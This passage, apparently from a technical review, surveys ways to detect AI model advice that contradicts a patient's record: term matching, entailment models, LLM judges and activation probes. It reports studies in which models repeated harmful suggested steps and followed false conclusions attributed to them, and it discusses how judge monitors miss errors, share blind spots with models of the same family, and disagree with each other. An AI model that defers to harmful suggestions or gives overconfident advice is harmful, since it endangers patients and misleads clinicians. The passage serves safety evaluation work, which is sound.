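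The judge's errors are also mostly missed warnings. When both people had labelled a treatment as advised against, the judge agreed with them in 86.3% of 293 cases, so it missed about 40 warnings. Across all 2,509 cases in which both people chose the same label, it was right 98.4% of the time on the simpler question of whether the reply advised against the treatment. That is also about 40 errors in total, so the judge almost never labelled a treatment as advised against when the two people had not. A detector that used this judge would raise some false alarms over correct warnings, but it would rarely miss a dangerous recommendation by misreading it as a warning. These cases are easier than average, since both people agreed on them, and all the coders belonged to the research team.

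### Finding the condition near the mention

Flathers and colleagues also asked 29 of the models to rate treatments from −3 to +3 as a first choice. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, the models gave the antipsychotics aripiprazole and risperidone average ratings of −0.3 and −0.4. Yet they recommended these drugs in 85% and 83% of their replies to clinicians who asked an open question or one about medication. The conditions attached to the recommendations explained the difference. A program that ignored those conditions would make the models seem to contradict themselves.

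The team therefore searched the text around each mention of the drugs. This covered the line with the mention, the two lines before it, the line after it, and the nearest heading in the ten lines above, up to 900 characters. In 291 of 293 replies, this text contained wording such as "augment", "second-line" or "partial response", which suggests that the models were recommending the drugs as an addition to another treatment that had not worked well enough. A similar search found a caution or time limit near mentions of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, in 539 of 541 replies about generalised anxiety.

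The appendix warns that a match in these searches "says that a term appears, not that it was recommended". The same warning applies to the conditions. The list of cautions for benzodiazepines includes "cognitive", presumably to catch side effects on thinking. But cognitive behavioural therapy is a standard treatment for anxiety, so a reply that listed it one line above a benzodiazepine would count as containing a caution. The 99.6% figure is therefore likely to be an overestimate, though the true figure may still be high because many replies probably matched another term as well.

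A window can also be too small. If a reply calls amoxicillin the usual choice and rules it out in a separate paragraph on allergies, the warning falls outside the window, and the program will wrongly record that the reply recommends amoxicillin.

### Word lists for certainty and permission

Counting words is cheaper than running a language model on every reply. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, used word lists to compare four small models with the most popular human comments on 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship-advice forum. Two of the scores are:

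$$\text{certainty} = \frac{\text{boosters}}{\text{boosters} + \text{hedges}} \qquad \text{leave ratio} = \frac{\text{leave words}}{\text{leave words} + \text{stay words}}$$

Boosters include "definitely", "clearly" and "never", and hedges include "might", "perhaps" and "I think". Leave words include "break up", "divorce" and "run", and stay words include "work on", "forgive" and "communicate". A separate score compares verbs of obligation, such as "must" and "should", with verbs of possibility, such as "might" and "could".

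The published lists have no rule for negation. "Definitely leave" and "Definitely do not leave" both contain one booster and one leave word, so both score 1 on certainty and 1 on the leave ratio. "In the long run" also counts as advice to leave. Such errors may matter little in an average over thousands of replies, but they would make the lists too unreliable for deciding whether to flag a single reply.

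Permission is the more useful idea for a detector. Van Nuenen distinguishes four levels: explicit permission ("you can leave"), conditional permission ("if he doesn't change, consider leaving"), a statement of what the person deserves ("you deserve better"), and sympathy ("that sounds really hard"). Only the first two come close to endorsing an action. In medicine, "She can take amoxicillin" would lead an allergic patient to take the drug, but a detector that searched only for imperatives would miss it.

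It might often miss such replies, because models tend to avoid commands. In the forum's human advice, action-oriented language outnumbered validation by about 5 to 1, while in the models' advice validation outnumbered action-oriented language by about 4 to 1. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the human comments favoured leaving, the models recommended it about half as often as people did. Other models may be more direct, since these were inexpensive ones, and the forum is an extreme comparison because its voting rewards bluntness.

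To check the word lists, two people compared 50 pairs of human and model replies. When both saw a clear difference, they agreed on which reply was more certain in 24 of 25 pairs, which leaned more towards leaving in 20 of 20, and which sounded more like therapy in 44 of 44. This is good evidence that readers can perceive the differences, but it measures how often the two people agreed with each other, not how often they agreed with the lists. The certainty figure also excludes half the pairs. Van Nuenen describes the lists as coarse tools for contrasting large sets of text, which seems right.

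### Counting only endorsed actions

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* coded a narrower question, whether a model repeated a particular bad suggestion. For each of 61 published case reports, a medical student drafted three to six next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose, and a clinician reviewed them. Clinicians then rated the harm each step could cause, from none to death, on a World Health Organization scale. Removing the harmless steps left 246.

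Each model received the case, these suggestions, and an instruction to do its own analysis. A judge then counted a step as repeated only if the reply recommended it, so mentioning a harmful step in order to reject it did not count.

GPT-4o repeated between 77.8% and 90.2% of the steps, depending on how harmful they were, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated between 11.1% and 39.0%. Each figure is the share of steps that appeared in at least one of 20 runs, so a doctor who asked once would see fewer. The figures also don't measure how often the advice contradicted the case, because a step could qualify as harmful for delaying the right diagnosis or exposing the patient to an unnecessary test, even if nothing in the case ruled it out.

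Knowing in advance which action to look for makes this kind of coding much easier. The judge had a short list of steps for each case and only had to decide whether the reply endorsed them. In a hospital, the program would first have to work out from the record which actions are dangerous for the patient.

### A combined detector

Concept matching can find the part of the record relevant to a drug, and action language can show whether the reply endorses that drug. The following example detector combines the two. Nobody has measured its accuracy.

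1. Convert the context into actions. "Allergies: penicillin (anaphylaxis)" contains no verb, so the program needs a rule that turns a severe allergy into "do not give penicillins".
2. Extract the actions in the reply, with their objects, polarity, strength and conditions.
3. Pair actions from the two texts that concern the same concept.
4. Keep a pair only if one text endorses the action and the other opposes it.
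5. Drop the pair if the record fails to meet a condition in the reply, or if a later entry cancels the warning.
6. Flag what remains and show the user both passages.

For steps 3 and 4, let d⁺ be the drug that one text endorses and d⁻ the drug or class that the other opposes. As before, U(d) contains the drug d, its ingredients and their classes. The pair conflicts when

$$d^- \in U(d^+)$$

Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so "start amoxicillin" conflicts with "do not give penicillins". Whether a recommendation and a prohibition conflict can depend on which one refers to the whole class. *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation* (2019) gives the example that administering an NSAID, a type of painkiller, covers administering aspirin or ibuprofen. "Avoid NSAIDs" therefore conflicts with "take ibuprofen", but "take an NSAID" does not have to conflict with "avoid aspirin",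 because ibuprofen would satisfy both.

The rule also catches needless warnings, such as advice to avoid penicillins after an allergist has cleared the woman to take amoxicillin.

Applied to replies like those in the overlap example, it gives:

| Reply | Shared concept | Endorses the drug | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Start amoxicillin for the chest infection." | Penicillins | Yes | Yes |
| "Despite her penicillin allergy, start amoxicillin." | Penicillins | Yes | Yes |
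| "Because of her penicillin allergy, avoid amoxicillin." | Penicillins | No | No |
| "Start levofloxacin for the chest infection." | None | Yes | No |

Polarity separates the middle two replies, which word overlap could not do. Once a reply is flagged, overlap can still help explain the error. If the reply shares no words with the allergy line, the model may have overlooked it, and if the reply repeats the line, the model has recommended the drug despite mentioning the allergy. Showing a doctor the overlap could help them judge the flag quickly.

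Step 1 is probably the weakest part. Records mostly state facts, and each fact needs its own rule to turn it into a prohibition. For example, nobody is likely to have written a rule about snorkelling for the guest in *SEAM* who cannot swim.

Errors also accumulate across steps. The detector has to extract actions from the context, extract actions from the reply, pair them and assign polarity. If each step succeeds for 90% of real contradictions and failures are independent, the detector catches about 66% of them (0.9⁴). To catch 80%, each step would have to succeed about 94.6% of the time.

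### A similar rule for conflicting research claims

The closest published methods compare medical texts with each other. *Towards Semantic Modeling of Contradictions and Disagreements* (2017) used medical concepts to find agreement and disagreement between guidelines, but tested the method on only twelve example sentences and seven organisations' breast-screening guidelines. A more recent system has exact thresholds.

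Bâra and Oprea (2026), in *Too much evidence, too little time*, describe SCEPTER, which searches PubMed for papers relevant to a clinical case and turns them into recommendations. A language model breaks each abstract into short claims and labels the relation in each one, such as "increases", "decreases" or "no effect". SCEPTER then flags claims a and b as contradictory when

$$0.5 \le \cos(u_a, u_b) < 0.8 \quad \text{and} \quad r_b \in \text{Opp}(r_a)$$

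Here, u lists the word weights for a claim, with more weight on words that are rare among the other claims. The cosine is 0 if two claims share no words and 1 if their weighted words match exactly. r is the relation in each claim, and Opp(r) is the set of relations that conflict with it. "Increases" conflicts with "decreases" and "no effect". Looser relations, such as "associated with" and "predicts", conflict only with "no effect".

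The two thresholds are meant to select claims that share a topic but are not duplicates. If the similarity between two claims is below 0.5, SCEPTER treats their topics as too different to conflict. At 0.8 or above, it treats the claims as duplicates even if their relations differ. This upper limit could discard the clearest conflicts. "Caffeine increases anxiety in university students" and "Caffeine decreases anxiety in university students" share five of their six words. If every word had equal weight, their similarity would be 5/6, or 0.83, and SCEPTER would merge them. Its actual weights could raise or lower that score.

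Bâra and Oprea ran SCEPTER on 150 cases from a university counselling service. On average, a case produced 69 claims, and the rule flagged six pairs of them as contradictory. Sixty-nine claims make 2,346 possible pairs, so the rule flagged roughly one in 390. Five psychologists rated the usefulness of the presentation of contradictory findings at 4.9 out of 5 on average. But the paper does not report how many flagged pairs really conflict, or how many conflicts the rule misses.

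The number of flags also depends on earlier settings. In one case, a stricter relevance filter cut the number of papers from 78 to 46 but raised the number of contradictory pairs from one to eight. Bâra and Oprea explain that papers on closely related topics are more likely to contain claims similar enough to compare.

SCEPTER only compares claims that can be true or false, so to check advice, a developer would have to replace its relation labels with polarity and find another way to test whether two statements share a topic. Bâra and Oprea justify comparing words on the grounds that one model writes all the claims under one prompt, which keeps the vocabulary consistent, but a patient's record and a model's reply lack that consistency. For example, "Penicillin (anaphylaxis)" and "Start amoxicillin 500 mg" share no words, so their similarity is 0 and SCEPTER's rule would never compare them.

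### False alarms when contradictions are rare

Suppose a hospital runs the combined detector on 10,000 replies, 2% of which contradict the patient's record, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

1. There are 200 contradictory replies and 9,800 acceptable ones.
2. The detector catches 80% of the 200, which gives 160 hits and 40 misses.
3. It wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800, which gives 490 false alarms.
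4. Its precision is 160 / (160 + 490), or about 25%.

So three out of four flags are wrong, even though the detector classifies almost 95% of replies correctly. The table shows the effect of changing one number.

| Setting | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Sensitivity raised to 95% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 160 | 98 | 62% |
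| Contradictions in 5% of replies | 400 | 475 | 46% |

Catching more contradictions hardly improves precision, because the false alarms come from the much larger group of acceptable replies. At 80% sensitivity, the detector would need a specificity of about 98.4% for half of its flags to be correct.

Misread warnings alone could prevent that. Suppose 1,000 of the acceptable replies correctly advise against a drug the patient cannot take. The judge in Flathers and colleagues' study failed to recognise about 14% of clear warnings. If a detector missed warnings at the same rate and treated them as endorsements, it would raise about 137 false alarms, close to its limit of 160 from all causes.

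Frequent false alarms lead to alert fatigue, where people stop paying attention even to correct alerts. *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) attributes this problem to older rule-based systems that warn about drug interactions and contraindications, and notes that clinicians often override these alerts. The paper's experiments tested how well models reproduce past prescriptions, so they don't show how many false alarms a doctor will tolerate.

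A doctor who received 100 replies a day would see six or seven flags, of which about five would be false. This may be bearable if each flag shows the allergy line next to the recommendation, since the doctor could dismiss a false one in seconds, but it would be much worse if the doctor had to search the record each time. A hospital could also interrupt the doctor only when a reply endorses something the record firmly prohibits, and list weaker conflicts for later review.

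### Blocking, revising or asking

After a flag, the system can block the reply, have the model revise it, or ask the user about the conflict.

Blocking is the safest response when a flag is correct but the most harmful when it is false. In the example above, the system would withhold 490 acceptable replies to stop 160 bad ones. That is worthwhile only if letting a bad reply through does more than about three times as much harm as withholding an acceptable one. It could easily be worthwhile for anaphylaxis, especially if the doctor can prescribe without the model, but it may not be for a mild interaction or for a patient with no other source of advice.

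The system can keep the conversation going by sending the reply back to the model for revision, along with the conflicting line from the record. This would probably fix many real contradictions, since repeating the allergy list corrected most of the errors in *RxEval*. But after a false alarm, telling the model that its advice is wrong could make it abandon a suitable drug. Ashrafi and Daneshjou found that several models followed a false conclusion when the prompt attributed it to them. Quoting the record and asking the model to check it again seems safer than announcing an error, although this too needs testing on replies that were already right.

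Another form of revision is to generate many replies and keep only the advice that most of them share. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs lowered the average share of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. It also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps that experts had suggested. This drop in potentially fatal steps overstates the benefit, because the 32.1% includes steps that appeared in only one run. Voting also can't remove an error that the model makes consistently, such as wrongly recommending amoxicillin in 18 of 20 runs.

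Asking is most useful when the record is unclear, as with an entry that reads only "penicillin: rash". If a note mentions an allergy test without giving the result, the system can ask for the result before recommending anything. The question should go to someone who can answer it, since a patient may not remember a childhood reaction. Answering questions also takes time, so a system that asked one for each of the 650 flags would tire its users much as alerts do.

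None of these responses affects the 40 contradictions that the detector misses. A doctor who has come to rely on the flags might check those replies less carefully than before.

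## Entailment models, language-model judges and internal probes

A detector built on hand-written rules catches only the conflicts its developers anticipated. A trained model may have learned that amoxicillin is a penicillin, or that snorkelling involves swimming, so it could catch conflicts that no rule covers. Developers can have such a model compare two texts (an entailment model) or grade a reply (an LLM judge), or they can read the numbers it computes as it processes the reply (a probe).

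### Entailment models

An entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis. Here the premise is the patient's record, and the hypothesis is a statement that expresses the advice. The model computes one score for each of three labels: entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), neutral and contradiction. It then converts the scores to probabilities. For contradiction:

$$P(\text{contradiction}) = \frac{e^{z_C}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_N} + e^{z_C}}$$

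where z_E, z_N and z_C are the scores for the three labels. The output is usually the label with the highest probability.

As a directive, "Start amoxicillin" can't serve as a hypothesis, but a program can convert it into a claim:

1. Extract the action from the reply, with its polarity.
2. Write a statement that must be true if the advice is sound. A recommendation becomes "Amoxicillin is appropriate for this patient", and a warning becomes "Amoxicillin is unsuitable for this patient".
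3. Keep any dose, route or condition, because the record may rule out 875 mg but allow 500 mg.
4. Compare the statement with the record and raise a flag if the label is "contradiction".

The label depends heavily on what the premise includes. The table shows the correct label for "Amoxicillin is appropriate for this patient" if the model uses only what the premise states.

| Premise | Label |
|---|---|
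| "Do not give amoxicillin." | Contradiction |
| "Allergies: penicillin (anaphylaxis)." | Neutral |
| The allergy line, plus "Amoxicillin is a penicillin." | Neutral |
| The allergy line, plus "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" and "Nobody who has had anaphylaxis after one penicillin should receive another." | Contradiction |

The allergy line alone gives "neutral" because two pieces of bridging knowledge are missing. A model may still answer "contradiction" because it learned both from its training text. It is more likely to have learned them for amoxicillin than for co-fluampicil, so its mistakes would probably mostly involve less familiar drugs.

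Flagging every "neutral" result would catch the amoxicillin, but it would also flag nearly every other prescription. "Levofloxacin is appropriate for this patient" is neutral too, because an allergy to penicillin doesn't establish that levofloxacin suits her. The better remedy is to add the relevant drug facts to the premise, though the detector is then limited by how well another program finds those facts.

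Many entailment models accept only short inputs, so a program has to split a long record into passages and flag the advice if any passage contradicts it. If the model wrongly finds a contradiction in 1% of passages, and its errors are independent, a record of 50 passages has about a 40% chance of causing a false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Splitting can also separate a fact from its correction, so the passage with the penicillin allergy would trigger a flag even if a later passage contained the allergist's note removing it.

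### Graded evidence in discharge summaries

For clinical text, current accuracy figures exist for a closely related decision. Ye, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, used language models to compare each sentence of a hospital discharge summary with the patient's record. They replaced the three entailment labels with four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The record explicitly supports the sentence | The summary and the record both list azithromycin 500 mg |
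| E2 | The record supports it indirectly | "The patient has diabetes", when the record shows only long-term metformin |
| E3 | The record does not support it | An appendectomy that appears nowhere in the record |
| E4 | The record contradicts it | Tuberculosis, when the record lists pneumonia |

CuraView turns each patient's record into a graph that links diagnoses, drugs, test results and other entries. For each sentence, it retrieves the 20 most similar entries and their immediate neighbours. A language model compares the sentence with this evidence and assigns a grade, checking for contradiction first. To assign an E4 grade, the model must cite the conflicting record, which a doctor can check.

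The test used 1,103 sentences from 50 patients. All figures are percentages, and the last column counts both unsupported sentences (E3) and contradictions (E4) as errors.

| Model | E4 recall | E4 precision | E4 F1 | E3 and E4 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 43.0 | 77.9 | 55.4 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on unfiltered examples | 74.8 | 86.7 | 80.3 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on filtered examples | 90.9 | 76.5 | 83.1 | 82.3 |
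| Qwen3-Plus, a larger commercial model | 74.5 | 84.2 | 79.1 | 65.8 |

Ye and colleagues credit much of this performance to the graph. Their comparison method, which retrieves plain text instead, had an F1 of 63.9%, but it used Qwen3-Plus. With the graph, Qwen3-Plus scored 65.8% on the broader measure, only about two points higher. Qwen3-14B scored 77.7% on that measure without extra training, and training added about five points. Most of the advantage over the comparison method therefore seems to come from using a different model.

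The errors are also artificial. A language model inserted them by rewriting sentences, and the labels come from its own notes on what it changed. Reviewers who manually checked a sample agreed with about 97% of the labels, so the labels are probably accurate. It is less clear whether the errors resemble those models make on their own.

One of the paper's own tests suggests they don't. The team ran the detector on summaries that Meditron-7B, a medical model, wrote for 25 patients. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences and classed 38 of the 45 as invented facts. Only about 5% of the training examples were invented facts, and the detector's F1 for that type was 11.1%, the lowest of the seven types. No physician checked the 45 flags, so the 29% error rate for Meditron-7B's summaries is a weak estimate.

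Precision would also fall in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. The rewriting program alters 40% of sentences by default. If the test had that share, the detector wrongly flagged about 19% of the unaltered sentences. The paper cites an earlier study in which clinicians found unsupported or false content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from model-written summaries. At that rate, about 7% of the detector's flags would be correct. That estimate would be slightly higher if the test had a lower share of altered sentences.

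CuraView would probably miss the amoxicillin error. Its graph contains what the record states but no general rules about contraindications or drug interactions, so it has the same gap as an entailment model that lacks bridging knowledge. The team also excluded discharge instructions, the part of a summary that tells the patient what to do, from the test because they couldn't determine whether most of that advice was right from the records alone.

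### What the judge has to look for

An LLM judge receives the record, the reply and a written criterion, and returns a verdict, sometimes with a probability or an explanation. It can use medical knowledge from its training, so nobody has to supply each drug fact, but the criterion determines which errors it reports.

Liu and colleagues published the criteria for the judges they compared. Under the criterion for context inconsistency, a judge reports an error if the reply makes a "substantive factual claim" that the context contradicts or doesn't support, and must not report one if "the response merely omits contextual details". The reply "Start amoxicillin 500 mg every 8 hours" makes no factual claim and omits the patient's allergy, so a judge that applied these instructions perfectly would pass it.

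Two alternative criteria are whether the reply ignores a relevant fact and whether it endorses an action that the record rules out. The table shows how all three criteria apply to replies about the woman with the penicillin allergy.

| Reply | False claim about her record? | Relevant fact ignored? | Ruled-out action endorsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Start amoxicillin." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "She has no allergies, so start amoxicillin." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
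| "Despite her penicillin allergy, start amoxicillin." | No | No | Yes |
| "Start levofloxacin." | No | Unclear | No |

Only the last criterion gives the right answer for all four. Asking whether a reply ignored a fact fails when the reply mentions the allergy and prescribes the drug anyway. That question is also hard to answer for the levofloxacin reply, because the model may have chosen that drug because of the allergy without saying so.

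Pan and colleagues' detector, a system of AI agents that traces the source of each finding, uses broader criteria. It also checks for neglected context and for harmful advice such as contraindicated treatments, so it should flag the bare amoxicillin reply. Its overall accuracy doesn't show how often it would, because that score also covers invented facts, faulty reasoning and incorrect citations.

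A developer could also put the safety rule into the model's instructions, for example "Never recommend a drug that the allergy list rules out". A breach would then count as a broken instruction under Liu and colleagues' criterion. But their judges were worse at detecting broken instructions than context errors. The best balanced accuracy on broken instructions was 78.9%, from gpt-6-sol, and the lightweight classifier pplx fell from 82.7% on context errors to 71.1%. None of the six datasets in the comparison was clinical.

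pplx caught 96% of replies with at least three context errors but only 57% of those with one, while gpt-6-sol caught 91% of those with one. A dangerous prescription may be the only mistake in an otherwise careful answer, so pplx's average score probably overstates how well it would catch such an error.

The main attraction of pplx is that it is cheap. It is a decision model that picks from a fixed set of labels and gives a probability for each, without writing any text. Checking 1,000 replies against their short contexts cost about $0.03 with pplx and $4.10 with gpt-6-sol. At the same prices, checking 10,000 replies against records of 78,000 tokens each, the average in Basu's study of clinical records, would cost about $16 with pplx and $1,560 with gpt-6-sol.

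Liu and colleagues also combined two decision models, pplx and jev, in a cascade. pplx decided the cases in which it was most confident and sent the rest to jev. This raised balanced accuracy on context errors to 84.6%, and the cascade worked best when pplx sent 20–30% of cases to jev. The gain is possible partly because different judges make different mistakes. For example, pplx and gpt-6-sol were both wrong on only 4% of the context cases.

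A judge's stated confidence cannot safely replace a second opinion. Across all error types, gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts and in 69% of its wrong ones.

### When two judges disagree

The choice of judge can change the result of a study as well as the verdict on a single reply. Afrasyab (2026) tested this in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 each answered 300 clinical questions, many of which lacked important details, under two prompts. One prompt asked only for a safe and accurate answer. The other told the model to list the available and missing evidence, decide whether the evidence was sufficient, and avoid a definite answer if it wasn't.

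The study measured unsafe overconfidence, which means giving a definite diagnosis or treatment despite missing or contradictory information, without admitting uncertainty or asking for what is missing. This overlaps with context-contradicting advice but is a different failure, because a model can be overconfident even when the patient's record doesn't rule out any diagnosis or treatment.

When the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, scored the replies, the cautious prompt cut the rate by 24.6 points, from 49.3% to 24.7%. When Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same 1,200 pairs of replies with the same criteria, the reduction was only 13.1 points.

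Across 3,534 replies, including some from additional tests, the judges agreed on 67%. Given how often each judge called replies unsafe, they would have agreed on about 59% by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.19. GPT-5.4-nano called 1,147 replies unsafe that Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened 15 times.

Three physicians then rated replies without knowing which model or prompt had produced them, or what the judges had decided. Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings for a set of 90 replies that included many on which the judges disagreed. That physician had called 87.8% of the replies unsafe, compared with 5.8% in an earlier set, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90. The other two agreed on 97.1% of the replies they could judge. They rated as safe all 46 replies that Sonnet had called safe and GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe.

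Another set of 72 replies focused on the conditions most likely to produce unsafe answers. The physicians could judge 66 of them and found six unsafe by majority vote. GPT-5.4-nano caught all six but also flagged about 27 of the 60 safe replies, for a specificity of 55%. Sonnet had scored 44 of the 66, with a specificity of 98%. The physicians' verdicts therefore support Sonnet's low false-alarm rate, but only one of those 44 replies was unsafe, which is too few to estimate how many unsafe replies it misses.

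A researcher who knows a judge's error rates might hope to correct the headline figure. If p is the true share of unsafe replies, the share that the judge flags should be

$$\text{flagged} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - p) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

A judge with 100% sensitivity and 55% specificity would flag 45% of replies even if none were unsafe. Under the cautious prompt, the judge flagged only 24.7%, so its specificity there must be at least 75%. It therefore raises fewer false alarms about cautious replies than about those in the physicians' sample.

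The estimated size of the improvement depends on specificity. The 49.3% flag rate under the ordinary prompt corresponds to a true rate of about 8% if specificity is 55%, but 33% if it is 75%. If the true rate started at 8%, it could not have fallen by the reported 24.7 points. The physicians found few unsafe replies in any of their samples, which makes the 8% estimate more plausible.

The cautious prompt did change the models' behaviour. When Afrasyab kept the same headings but told the models to commit to a definite answer, GPT-5.4-nano rated 79.8% of replies unsafe, compared with 22.9% under the cautious prompt on the same cases, so the judge was not just approving the headings. But some of the added caution was unhelpful, because the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% on cases with enough information for a diagnosis. For Gemini 3.5 Flash it fell from 75% to 17%, although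 these figures also come from a single LLM judge.

Another part of the study put contradictions into the context. A model reversed one explicit finding in each case, for example by adding a pathology report with the opposite result, and a clinician judged 24 of 25 sampled changes valid. In the penicillin example, the equivalent would be a second note that reads "no drug allergies". The right response is to point out the conflict and ask about it, because either note could be wrong.

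The cautious prompt reduced overconfidence on these cases by 19.3 points according to GPT-5.4-nano's scores, and by 5.5 points according to Sonnet's. For Gemini, the prompt increased overconfidence according to GPT-5.4-nano's scores but reduced it according to Sonnet's. Afrasyab treats these results as exploratory, which seems right. He was the sole author and his own company funded the study, but he published a result that casts doubt on his headline number.

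A failure rate from one judge therefore depends on both the model and the judge. It can still show that one model is much worse than another, provided the judge makes similar errors on both. To estimate how often patients would receive bad advice, researchers need clinicians to label a random sample of replies from every model and prompt they compare, including replies that the judge passed. Correcting for the judge's errors can also raise the estimated failure rate. Pan and colleagues' detector found errors in more than 74% of answers on average, but the true share would be about 85% if the detector's precision and recall were the same as in its validation test.

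Most medical studies fall short of this. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies that used LLM judges. Thirteen had no human validators, and the rest had a median of three. None tested whether the judge took the patient's context into account, which is the ability that matters most for catching a forbidden drug.

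The review also warns about judges from the same family as the model they grade. GPT models were the only judges in 27 of the 49 studies. If a GPT model fails to identify co-fluampicil as containing a penicillin, a GPT judge may make the same error and rate the prescription as safe. The concern is reasonable, but only two of the studies tested whether judges favour their own family's output. Using a judge from another family reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the two models may have been trained on much of the same text.

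### Reading a conflict from a model's activations

A probe can check advice without asking a model for a verdict. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, used one model, which they call the observer, to read text that another model had written. The method therefore works even when the writer's internal states are not available, as with most commercial models. It works as follows:

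1. Join the source text and the sentence to be checked, and run them through the observer once.
2. At the final full stop, record the activations at one layer. These form a list of numbers, h.
3. Repeat this for many sentences with known labels, and train a classifier to find the weights w and constant b that best separate unsupported or contradictory sentences from sound ones.
4. For a new sentence, compute

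$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

and flag it if s is above 0.

The weights w define a direction in activation space. The further the activations lie along this direction, the higher the probe's score for a conflict.

Two of the test sets contained news summaries into which a model had inserted made-up details. A third, ContraTales, has 2,000 examples of short stories, each with one consistent ending and one that contradicts a fact about a character. The first sentence states the fact, and the next few are about something else. In one story, Sarah is allergic to peanuts but eats a friend's PB&J sandwich. As with amoxicillin, the reader has to know what the sandwich contains to notice the contradiction.

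| Method | F1 on CNN/Daily Mail news | F1 on ContraTales |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma-2-9B | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Word overlap | about 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Named entities | not stated | 0.55 |
| Attention patterns | 0.91 to 0.94 | 0.48 |

The news result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model wrote the false details on request and may have left traces in the style. ContraTales is the more relevant test, and the probe's margin there is modest. If half the endings are contradictory, a detector that flagged every ending would have an F1 of 0.67. A larger observer, Gemma-2-27B, reached 0.84. Training the 9B observer on 1,000 sound endings raised its score to 0.89, though some of that gain may come from learning how the stories are written.

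O'Neill and colleagues tested whether the direction affects what a model writes by adding it to Gemma-2-2B's activations as the model began each news summary. They generated 128 summaries at each strength and had GPT-4.1 judge whether each contained unsupported or contradictory content. GPT-4.1 found such content in 86% of summaries at the strongest positive setting and 35% at the strongest negative setting, though 84% of the summaries at that negative setting were repetitive.

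The direction clearly influences the output. But it may represent whether text is new or repeated as much as whether it contradicts the context, since a summary that keeps repeating a sentence has little room for new errors. Repetitive passages also scored lowest when the researchers ran a probe on a million passages of ordinary text, which supports this reading. The steering figures also come from only one judge, with the problems that Afrasyab found.

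O'Neill and colleagues did not test the probe on recommendations. The probe in Basu and colleagues' triage study came closer, but it detected hazards in the patient's case rather than conflicts between the case and a reply. The example of Sarah's sandwich is promising because it describes an action that a stated fact should rule out. But "Sarah ate the sandwich" is a description, and a probe trained on descriptions may not respond the same way to a recommendation such as "Start amoxicillin."

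A fair test would pair a reply recommending amoxicillin with two patient records, one with a penicillin allergy and one without, and pair a reply recommending levofloxacin with the allergic patient's record. A useful probe would give a high score only to amoxicillin for the allergic patient. If it scored amoxicillin the same with both records, it would be responding to the drug rather than the conflict.

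Even a probe that passed its tests would give a doctor only a number. O'Neill and colleagues traced their signal to a few of the observer model's layers, but that doesn't show which line in the record caused the alarm. An LLM judge can at least quote the allergy from the record, and a doctor can check the quotation in seconds.

The table compares these detectors with the word-based ones. The prices are for the short texts in Liu and colleagues' test.

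| Detector | Input | Cost | Transparency | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and term matching | Record, reply, medical terminology | Very low | High: shows the matching terms | A conflict between terms that the terminology doesn't link |
| Combined word-based detector | The same, plus rules for actions | Low, unless a language model extracts the actions | High: shows the advice and the conflicting line | A fact that no rule turns into a prohibition |
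| Entailment model | A passage of the record and a statement made from the reply | Low | Medium: shows the passage and a label | A conflict that needs missing bridging knowledge |
| Decision model | Record, reply, criterion | $0.03 to $0.41 per 1,000 checks | Low: a label and a probability | A single or subtle error in a good reply |
| LLM judge that writes text | Record, reply, criterion | About $4 per 1,000 checks | Medium: can give reasons, which may be wrong | An error outside the criterion, or a gap in its own knowledge |
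| Probe | Record and reply, run through an open model | One pass through that model, plus labelled training examples | Low: a score | A conflict unlike its training examples |

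## Measuring the failure on patient records and in clinics

Before a hospital relies on a model, it needs to know how often the model contradicts real patients' records. No published study appears to have measured exactly this. Four studies come close, but their figures range from under 1% to over 90%, mainly because they count different things.

### What a rate has to specify

Suppose a model advises on 1,000 patients and makes five recommendations for each. For 100 of the patients, the record rules out a common treatment. The model recommends a forbidden drug for eight of these 100 patients, and for two of the eight it recommends two forbidden drugs, which makes ten bad recommendations.

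| Unit and denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations among all recommendations | 10 / 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Patients with a bad recommendation among all patients | 8 / 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Patients with a bad recommendation among those with a conflict to miss | 8 / 100 | 8% |

All three rates describe the same mistakes. The last two are related by

$$\frac{\text{failures}}{\text{all patients}} = \frac{\text{patients with a conflict}}{\text{all patients}} \times \frac{\text{failures}}{\text{patients with a conflict}}$$

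which here is 0.8% = 10% × 8%. If another hospital had 300 such patients per 1,000, the same model would fail about 24 of them, and its rate among all patients would be three times as high. The rate among patients with a conflict is therefore better for comparing models, while the rate among all patients tells a hospital how many errors to expect.

Dropping difficult cases also changes the denominator. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous primary-care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters in which the system's confidence passed a threshold. In the excluded encounters, the match rate was 87.0%.

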